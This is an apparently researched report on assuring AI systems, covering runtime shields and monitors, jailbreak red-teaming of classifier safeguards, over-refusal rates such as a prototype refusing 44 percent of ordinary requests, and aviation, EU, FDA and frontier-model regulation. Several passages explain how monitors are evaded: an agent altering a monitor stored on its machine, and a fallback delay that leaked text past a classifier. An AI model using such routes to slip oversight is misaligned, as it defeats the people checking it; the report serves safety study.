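Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, even during training, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end. Shields can also speed up learning. In the water tank example, programs learned the best way to run the tank with or without a shield, but those with a shield learned it much sooner.

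Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) combined a shield with a verifier in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*. In their robot, a large model interprets images and instructions and sends a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives distance measurements and chooses the action. Before deployment, a verifier identifies regions of distance measurements and context in which the small network's choices are safe, with a small statistical allowance for error. The shield checks actions only in the remaining regions, where the verifier has in effect returned "unknown".

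In tests on three simulated robot tasks, the robots never broke a safety rule while the shield was active. The shield rarely overrode the small network, and performance fell only slightly. Corsi and colleagues also moved one of the trained controllers, without retraining it, to a physical robot, where the check on each action is only as reliable as the distance sensors.

### When shields fail

A shield's guarantee holds only if its model of the world is right. Könighofer and colleagues add that no shield exists if the system can reach a state with no safe action, in which case engineers have to accept a weaker requirement. Shields can handle models with billions of states, but modeling a real environment may take far more.

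One way to reduce the computation is to look only a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) reports a test of this on Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Looking ten steps ahead raised the scores, but with three or four ghosts the player was still surrounded before finishing the game.

Small risks can also add up. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a system that must keep its chance of failure over four steps at or below 10 percent, where one of the available actions fails 10 percent of the time. Taking that action once is acceptable. But if a shield allows it at every step because the system could still choose safe actions afterwards, the total risk can reach 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The shield therefore has to track the risk already taken.

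The fallback may be the weak part of the system. *Aero-VPA* (2026) tested a shield that can take over from a learned controller flying a drone among trees. The shield cut crashes from 27 to 9 in 36 missions, but 7 of those 9 happened while the shield was flying the drone. The developers also used these missions to improve the shield, so it may do worse on new ones. An overseer should ask how often a system crashes after the fallback takes over, since a system with a poor fallback can still have a low overall crash rate.

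Repeated checks take time too. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with a method that repairs the controller's safety certificate once for each new obstacle. Over 200 runs in one setting, shielding took 573 seconds and the repair method took 96. The developers of the repair method made this comparison, but it is plausible that a single repair takes less time than repeated checks when the same obstacle keeps coming up.

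### Which rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies the rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and stop it. Such a rule must apply to each run separately, and every violation must occur at a definite step and be provable from the record up to that step. Rules of the form "never do X" meet these conditions, but many other reasonable rules don't.

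| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a message after reading a private file | Yes | It can stop the program just before the message goes out |
| Eventually answer every request | No | However long the silence, an answer may still come |
| Answer within 60 seconds | It can only detect a violation | Stopping the program doesn't stop the clock |
| Never let more than 1,000 program steps pass without an answer | Yes | It can stop the program at step 1,000 |
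| Do not leak a secret | No | It depends on what the program would have done if the secret were different |

The fourth rule is enforceable only in a technical sense, because the user still gets no answer. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues extend Schneider's theory to events that a monitor can observe but not prevent. The clearest example is the passage of time.

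A monitor that sees only one conversation can't always determine whether a reply leaks private information. Suppose a medical chatbot tells a caller, "I can't discuss that patient." If it says this about every patient, the caller learns nothing, but if it says this only about patients with a certain illness, the reply reveals the diagnosis. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as never opening medical records during calls from outsiders, but this also blocks harmless uses of the records.

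Schneider also sets two conditions on the monitor. It must observe every relevant action, so a monitor that enforces a rule about messages has to cover every way the program can send one. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor. An AI agent that can edit files on its own machine might change a monitor stored there, so the monitor should run elsewhere, under an account the agent can't use.

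Checking simple rules takes little time for agents built on language models. *AgentSpec* (2025) measured 2.8 milliseconds per check for agents that write code, whose runs took 25 seconds on average, so a hundred checks would add about 1 percent to the running time. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that five of six monitoring systems didn't report their overhead in any usable form, so this figure may not be typical.

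*Toward Safe LLM Agents* also points out that a monitor checking one action can't evaluate actions the agent hasn't generated yet. Deleting a backup is harmless if the original survives and disastrous if the agent deletes the original next. A monitor that keeps a record of the first deletion can block the second, but it would be hard to know in advance that the first was a mistake.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking actions that failed rule checks could raise the share of tasks an agent completed, because some of those actions would have silently damaged data the agent needed. But stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause damage, for example if it has taken a customer's payment but not yet placed the order.

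### Most alarms are false

Monitoring a chatbot is harder because no simple formula determines whether a request is dangerous. The monitor is usually another learned model, and it makes mistakes. When dangerous requests are rare, even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 99 percent of dangerous requests finds 99 of them. If it also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The next table shows the results when the monitor flags different shares of harmless requests.

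| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the 0.1 percent monitor creates about 840 hours of work. If the 10 million requests arrive in one day, the service needs about 105 full-time reviewers. They also have to stay alert even though 99 of every 100 cases are harmless. If they dismiss one real case in ten, the service stops 89 dangerous requests instead of 99.

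The service can avoid this work by refusing every flagged request automatically. About 10,000 harmless requests then go unanswered, which may be acceptable if each user only gets a polite refusal, but not if each alarm closes an account or leads to a police report.

A second check on the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms. If it also catches 99 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones that reach it, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check wrongly flags the same harmless requests as the first, such as chemistry homework, most of the false alarms will remain.

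Monitoring accounts as well as single requests also helps. An attacker who sends 100 dangerous requests may well get one past a monitor that misses 1 percent of them, but will set off about 99 alarms. An ordinary user who sends 100 requests will set off 0.1 alarms on average. Repeated alarms are therefore much stronger evidence of misuse than a single one, although a toxicologist may trigger them every day for legitimate reasons.

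### Classifiers around a language model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented monitors for a large language model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) had a language model generate example conversations from a "constitution", a written set of permitted and forbidden topics, and trained two classifiers on those conversations. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer word by word as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

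The researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a subject. They offered up to $15,000 for one that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 4,700 hours of trying, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype they tested refused about 44 percent of ordinary requests, which would make it unusable as a product.

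Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to guard against chemical weapons misuse. It blocked 95 percent of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds it hadn't seen in training, while the model's own safety training blocked 14 percent. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed by 23.7 percent. The human testers spent their 4,700 hours on the earlier version and never attacked this one.

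One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a fault in the surrounding software. The classifier flagged the answer, but the system switched to the fallback too slowly, so users could still receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the flag.

Anthropic's next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reduced computation by checking conversations in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads internal values the model already computes while writing. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The second check is useful because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

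The table compares this system with three earlier designs. An "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the request. A serious hole is an attack that produced detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Serious holes found | Traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
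| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is the clearest improvement. If the older pair added about 24 percent to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 test, the newest system adds less than 1 percent.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the older pair's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious holes in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The testers also worked under different payment rules and, for some systems, on different questions. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

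Refusals fell less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but in their own measurements the older pair refused only 0.073 percent. At 0.05 percent, a service still refuses 5,000 of every 10 million requests. That rate includes correct refusals, which Cunningham and colleagues don't separate from mistaken ones.

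These classifiers cover a narrow range of extreme dangers, which probably helps keep refusals low, since few people ask about nerve agents. A monitor for bad medical advice or subtle fraud would have to classify a much larger share of ordinary conversations, so its refusal rate could be far higher.

### Does a way through always exist?

Testers found at least one serious vulnerability in each of the four systems. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that this is unavoidable. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), he presents a theorem that he takes to show that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

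The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where n is a large fixed number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for all but finitely many of them.

Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some forbidden prompt. A short program could then search through all forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it found such a proof, and output the prompt. If n is a million, writing n down takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length of perhaps 10,000 bits. A program of about 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that supposedly requires a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so no reliable checker can prove the statement when n is large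 enough.

But the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about such programs. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A filter that blocks every prompt is useless, but it is a finite set of guardrails that no prompt gets past. Any valid theorem of this kind must therefore require the filter to let permitted prompts through, as the theorem by Amer and colleagues does.

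Vassilev's version for real systems, which limit prompt length, has the same gap. As with outputs of limited length, an exact filter exists in principle, but a full list of forbidden prompts would be far too long to write. Cryptographers have stronger grounds for pessimism because, under standard assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can't reliably detect every harmful request that the model could interpret.

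Even a correct proof that some prompt can get past the safeguards would not show how often attackers find one. The prompt might be a common phrase or a string of random characters that nobody will type. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding it.

NIST concluded in June 2026 that developers should stop treating security as something they finish before release. It recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates to guardrails, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is good advice, but the theorem adds little support for it. A monitor is a finite checker, and it is still one after an update. If the theorem did imply that every fixed set of guardrails can be defeated, the same would be true of the set in place after each update.

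The better argument, which NIST also makes, is that defenders should aim to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest classifiers, roughly ten months of full-time work, and found one serious hole. That much work would deter most individuals, but probably not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Once someone publishes an attack, others can use it with almost no effort, so the speed of the next update matters a great deal.

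The developer has to measure the false alarm rate again after each update, because a new rule that stops a recent attack may also block thousands of harmless requests. Some regulators require monitoring after release.

How much a company can recover after an attack depends on the system. It can give an agent an account that can read a database but not delete anything, and keep backups that the agent can't reach. These limits protect the data even if every classifier misses the attack. But no one can take back a chatbot's answer once the user has read it.

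## What regulators and standards ask for

Regulators ask for test results, written arguments, limits on use and monitoring. None of the main rules now in force for aviation, high-risk AI in Europe, medical devices or frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) requires an exact proof that a learned model meets a property on every allowed input. Regulators differ most in what happens when the evidence they ask for is inconclusive.

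### The failure rates aviation expects

Aviation regulators sort failures by their worst effect and limit how often each kind may occur. For a failure that could destroy an aircraft, the limit is once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted system failures to cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours, assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be fatal, and divided the target equally among them. The training company Sassofia (2024) calls the figure of 100 an arbitrary assumption.

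The table gives the usual limits and the testing time that the zero-failure rule would require at 95 percent confidence if one copy of the system ran continuously. The last column gives the initial policy of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on parts that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

| Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Level of rigour | Testing without a failure | Learned parts accepted? |
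|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 342,000 years | No |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 3,400 years | No |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 34 years | Yes |
| Minor | No firm limit | D | – | Yes |

EASA's cut-off falls roughly where testing becomes feasible, since 100 simulators could complete the 34 years of testing in about four months. The agency says it chose the cut-off because it has little operating experience with learned parts and because there are no accepted ways yet to meet its hardest requirements.

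Aviation safety assessments don't usually estimate the probability of a software bug. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* treats a programming mistake as an "error" instead of a "failure". Developers control errors through development assurance, a documented process of writing requirements, reviewing designs and testing the result. The process is stricter at higher assurance levels.

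Neural networks fit this process badly. One standard check is whether the tests have exercised every part of the code, and it is worthless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every unit in a network is active to some degree on every input, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage.

The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result wouldn't be catastrophic. Multiple failures count as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. Two copies of the same network give little protection, because they make the same mistakes on the same inputs. A simple monitor with its own sensors is more likely to be independent. EASA's limit applies to the learned part, so a level C network might still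 be used in a more critical system if independent conventional parts contain its failures.

### EASA's evidence for a learned part

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 is non-binding guidance, but applicants already use it to plan their evidence. It replaces tracing code to requirements with "learning assurance", which covers the data, the training and the finished model.

The developer first defines the conditions in which the model is meant to operate, such as ranges of altitude, speed and weather. It then collects separate data for training, tuning and the final test. If the model does badly on the final test and the developer changes it, the old test set may no longer be valid for testing the revised model, for the same reason that retesting can make statistical certificates misleading.

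The tests should cover every pair of operating conditions. For example, a model with five inputs, each divided into ten ranges, has 1,000 pairs of ranges from different inputs, but 100,000 combinations of one range from each input. Covering the pairs is practical, though it can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together.

EASA also asks for a bound on how much worse the model may do in use than in development. One formula it gives for this gap is

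> √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures how many different patterns the type of model can fit. A network the size of the collision-avoidance networks has about 13,000 parameters. If d is also 13,000 and the developer has a million examples, the error rate in use could be 26 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing the bound to 0.1 points would take about 230 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are usually too loose for neural networks and suggests a large separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.8 million test examples estimate the error rate to within 0.1 points, whatever the size of the network.

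The developer then has to turn the error rate into a failure rate for the system. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours, and the conventional software around it misses 1 percent of those errors. The system then fails once in 100,000 hours, the limit for level C. This holds only if the two parts fail independently, and EASA tells developers to check that. It also warns that these error rates are averages over all inputs and acknowledges that connecting them to a safety analysis is still difficult.

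After approval, the developer has to keep recording data to check that the aircraft still operates in the conditions assumed during design. EASA doesn't yet accept models that continue to learn in use.

### Formal methods in aviation

EASA describes formal methods, which include the verifiers discussed earlier, as "promising" for showing robustness but "limited to local evaluations", each of which covers a small region around one input. The agency treats verifiers mainly as a better way to test. It suggests using them to search for counterexamples, which the developer can add to the training data.

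EASA comes closest to asking for proof in its requirements for the stage after training. A developer usually has to convert the trained model to run on an aircraft's computer, perhaps with lower-precision arithmetic, and must show that the conversion hasn't damaged the model's specified properties. EASA expects developers to need specific verification methods for this, such as formal methods. In the worst case, comparing two networks is no easier than verifying one, because one of the two could always output 0, and checking whether the other does the same is coNP-hard. In practice, the original and converted models are nearly identical, which probably makes the comparison easier.

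EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports a 2023 trial in which EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use by ground maintenance crews. The methods could check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but needed further development to handle larger models. Faster tools haven't removed this limit, and Kaulen and colleagues still called neural network verification an open problem in 2025.

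In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if its users fully and independently verify its output. By the same reasoning, regulators may find it easier to accept a verifier that writes out a proof a small program can check than one that only outputs "holds".

### Which aviation rules are still drafts

Most aviation rules written specifically for machine learning are unfinished.

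| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Proposed in June 2026 |
| EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed in November 2025 |
| Joint industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

EASA (2026) opened the third issue of the concept paper for comment until August. This issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. The proposed specifications are meant to carry the EU AI Act's requirements into aviation law. EASA plans to follow them with accepted ways of complying, then change the rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages.

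Engineers from industry and regulators are writing the joint standard through SAE International and EUROCAE. In a 2025 slide presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, their committee reported about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, up to level C on aircraft. For air traffic software, it goes one level higher than EASA initially accepts. The draft takes a statistical approach, and in the slides the committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

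The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm. The network is classed as level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed that such evidence could meet the existing rules. The FAA thinks the draft standard focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on measuring the finished one. It wants figures for the model's expected error, the confidence in that estimate and the model's sensitivity to small input changes. That concern seems fair, because a careful development process can still produce a bad network.

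### The EU AI Act and the word "appropriate"

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles matter most for certification.

Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the developer, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The Act therefore allows for some failures, up to a limit the provider sets.

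Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. Providers must take appropriate measures against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after sale, in proportion to their risks. NIST's advice to keep updating guardrails, by contrast, is voluntary.

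Suppose a verifier proves that a credit model's decision does not depend on the applicant's sex for 98 percent of possible inputs, and returns "unknown" for the rest. Articles 9 and 15 do not determine whether this result is a pass or a fail. The provider could argue that few real applicants fall in the undecided 2 percent, that random tests there found no violations, and that it will monitor those cases. It could also rely on tests alone. The word "appropriate" allows either approach. This flexibility is sensible for a law that covers everything from exam software to power grids, but it also lets a provider choose the evidence that suits its model.

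For most of the listed uses, including credit, the provider assesses its own compliance. A national authority can demand the documents later and order the provider to fix or withdraw the system. Unlike New York's Local Law 144, the Act doesn't require an independent auditor for these uses, though the duties it imposes cover much more than selection rates.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start date for credit, employment and similar systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the amendment also changes the EU's main aviation law.

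Late standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards to support the Act, and missed their original 2025 deadline. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a listed standard, each provider has to work out what "appropriate" means and defend its answer.

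### The international standard on formal methods

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is a standard for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers how to state a property, such as stability, over a defined set of inputs. A network is stable if its output stays the same, or nearly so, across the whole set. The standard also covers which kinds of method suit which networks and when in a system's life to use them. These methods include the solvers and bounding techniques described earlier.

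The standard is voluntary and sets no pass mark. It doesn't specify how large the input region must be or how many regions a developer must check. A developer could therefore follow it carefully and prove robustness only to changes too small to matter. It still helps overseers by giving them and developers a common way to describe what a proof covers.

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

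The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device by what it does for patients. For the riskiest devices, the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with a clinical study. For most AI devices, the manufacturer instead shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which can involve much less clinical evidence.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a device that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. In a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, described in the FDA's announcement, the device correctly identified 87.4 percent of patients with more than mild damage and 89.5 percent of those without it. The FDA therefore accepted a device that missed about one in eight of the cases it was meant to detect.

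The FDA still had good reason to authorise the device. According to the announcement, about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, so for many patients the alternative was no examination. The device can also decline to give a result when the photographs are too poor. Staff can then take new ones or refer the patient to a specialist, so an "unknown" for one patient is much easier to handle than one about the whole model.

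Retraining is a problem for this kind of approval, because clinical evidence about one model may not apply to the next version. Congress addressed this in 2022 by allowing predetermined change control plans, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for making and testing each change, including the results it must achieve
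- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain an eye-screening model on photographs from a new camera. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many cases as the old one in a fresh set of patients. If it does, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it doesn't, or if the manufacturer wants it to detect a different disease, the plan doesn't allow the release.

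A manufacturer that keeps testing new versions may eventually get a bad one through by chance, as can happen with statistical certificates. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts, and the manufacturer should keep monitoring the device after each update.

### Safety cases for frontier models

No clinical trial can cover everything people do with a general-purpose model. Some developers therefore write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long relied on safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms.

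A safety case for a chatbot might claim that releasing it won't give substantial help to someone making a chemical weapon. The developer could support this by claiming that the model refuses most such requests, that a classifier blocks most attempts to get around the refusals, and that staff notice accounts that keep trying. Each of these narrower claims needs its own evidence, such as red-teaming results or false alarm rates. The overseer can see which claim is weakest and whether the safeguards might all fail together. But a well-organised argument can still be wrong, and the developer usually writes the case and chooses the evidence.

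Companies also publish risk reports, which describe a model's dangerous abilities and explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Companies first produced such documents under voluntary commitments, and the law now requires parts of them.

In Europe, the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail, and developers that sign it send the European Commission a report on each such model explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. The Commission can request information and fine developers, but they don't need its approval to release a model.

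California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law penalises a developer that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about its risks, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk for a model.

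### Proposals to block dangerous models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The rules would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

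David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning rules that end up benefiting the companies they are supposed to control. Large laboratories already have safety teams and can afford outside testing, but the same duties could keep a smaller rival out of the market. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California does with a revenue threshold, though the largest companies may still help write the tests they have to pass.

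Safety advocates had objected to an earlier Anthropic bill for the opposite reason. They considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, would override some state laws, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called imprecise.

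That last condition reverses the burden of proof used in aviation, where a manufacturer must show that its system is safe enough to get approval. Under the leaked bill, the government would have to allow a model's release unless it could show that the model was dangerous. Officials would need something close to a counterexample to a property that nobody can state precisely, in a model that the developer understands better than they do. If the government had wide power to block releases, however, officials could stop a useful model on weak evidence.

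The table compares the rules in force with the aviation guidance and the leaked bill.

| Field | Property | Evidence accepted | Who must show it | If the answer is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EASA guidance) | Failures stay within the limit in stated conditions | Independent tests, error estimates with margins, monitoring; formal methods as support | Manufacturer | No approval until the manufacturer finds better evidence, redesigns the system or limits its use |
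| Credit scoring (EU, from December 2027) | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, acceptable remaining risk | Tests against thresholds set in advance, documents, monitoring | Provider, by self-assessment | The provider decides, and an authority can challenge the decision later |
| Medical devices (US) | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing device | Clinical or performance studies, plans for changes | Manufacturer | The FDA can ask for more data or refuse |
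| Frontier models (EU) | Developer assesses and reduces systemic risks | Evaluations, red-teaming, model reports | Developer | Release can go ahead, and the Commission can step in |
| Frontier models (California) | Developer follows its published framework | Published risk assessments, incident reports | Developer | Release can go ahead if the framework allows it |
| Frontier models (leaked Anthropic bill) | No imminent catastrophic risk | Evidence presented in court | Government, if it wants to block | Release goes ahead |

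## Weighing the evidence in a deployment decision

People deciding whether to deploy a model usually have several kinds of evidence, none of which covers the whole question. The table compares the main kinds.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it assumes | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proof | No allowed input breaks the property | The property is the right one, and the deployed model matches the verified one | Seconds to days for small networks, infeasible for large ones | The harm lies outside the property, or rounding breaks it |
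| Random tests without failure | The failure rate is below a limit, with stated confidence | The tests resemble real use, and the judge recognises failures | About 3 tests divided by the limit | Inputs shift, or attackers search for failures |
| Red-teaming | Certain failures exist, and finding them took a certain effort | The testers are as skilled as real attackers | Weeks or months of expert work | Nobody thinks of the right attack |
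| Fairness audit | Groups have similar rates | The records are complete and come from the deployed model | Little computation, but a lot of data for small groups | The disparity is in a subgroup nobody checked |
| Monitor | Each action that goes ahead has passed a check | The monitor sees every relevant action, and the fallback is safe | Computation on every action, plus false alarms | It misses the same cases as the model, or acts too late |
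| Expert judgement | An informed view of risks that no test covers | The experts are independent and open about their doubts | A few days of discussion | The experts share a blind spot |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) judges a formal proof by its soundness, the quality of the tool that produced it, and how closely the verified model matches the implemented one. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats a proof's limits as part of its value, because a reader can inspect the property proved and the assumptions behind it. The limits of a red-team report are rarely as easy to see as those of a proof.

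Two kinds of evidence with the same weakness add little to each other. For example, if random tests and a fairness audit both use a lender's past records, neither will cover people who never applied.

### Who has to prove it

Suppose a regulator receives 100 models, of which 90 are safe. A sound verifier proves 60 of them safe, finds counterexamples in 6 and returns "unknown" for 34, of which 30 are safe and 4 are not. If the regulator refuses all 34, the public loses 30 safe models. If it approves them, 4 unsafe models go into use. Approving them is better on average than refusing them only if an unsafe model does less than 7.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Software that sorts photographs may meet that condition, but software that flies an aircraft does not.

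In practice the regulator doesn't know these numbers, and its own rule will change them. If "unknown" counts as a pass, a supplier with a bad model gains by making it hard to check. If two of the six refuted models had escaped refutation this way, the unknowns would contain six unsafe models, and the break-even ratio would fall from 7.5 to 5. Counting "unknown" as a refusal instead gives suppliers a reason to build models that verifiers can check. That incentive is probably the best argument for placing the burden of proof on developers, who also know their models best and profit from releasing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related demand, that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

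Requiring proof that nobody can supply amounts to a ban, and banning the eye-screening device would have harmed patients. A regulator can instead approve a model for a narrower use, where a failure does less damage, while the developer collects better evidence.

### How much testing a use justifies

If each use of a system is worth b dollars and each failure costs c dollars, the system does more good than harm only if its failure rate p satisfies

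> p < b/c.

If each use is worth $1 and a failure costs $10 million, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 10 million. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 30 million tests without a failure. At one test per second, the tests would take nearly a year, but 1,000 copies running in parallel would finish in about eight hours.

If each test costs one cent, the whole set costs $300,000. A service with 100 million uses a year can easily afford this. A specialist tool that people will use only 100,000 times can't, since its total benefit is $100,000. Its developer would do better to limit the damage. For example, if the tool moves money, a cap on transfers might reduce the worst loss from $10 million to $10,000. The required rate is then 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 tests, which cost $300 in total, are enough.

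The threshold is a break-even point, so a system that barely meets it produces no net benefit. The calculation also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A company may earn the dollar while a stranger suffers the $10 million loss, and the stranger may reasonably want a stricter limit.

### When a second safeguard adds nothing

A monitor seems to offer a much cheaper way to reach the same threshold. Suppose the developer has shown that the model fails less than once in 100,000 uses, which takes about 300,000 tests. It then adds a monitor that misses 1 percent of failures. Multiplying the two rates gives

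> 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000,

which meets the limit with a hundredth of the tests.

If a model fails on 1 in 100,000 inputs and the limit is 1 in 10 million, adding a monitor meets the limit only if the monitor misses no more than 1 percent of this model's own failures. Developers usually measure the miss rate on known attacks or invented examples instead, and assume it will be the same for the failures the model actually produces. In the worst case, the monitor misses all of the model's failures, and the combined failure rate is still 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit.

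Partial overlap is more likely. If 5 percent of the model's failures are of a subtle type that the monitor always misses, and the monitor misses 1 percent of the rest, it misses about 6 percent in total. The combined failure rate is then about 1 in 1.7 million, six times the limit.

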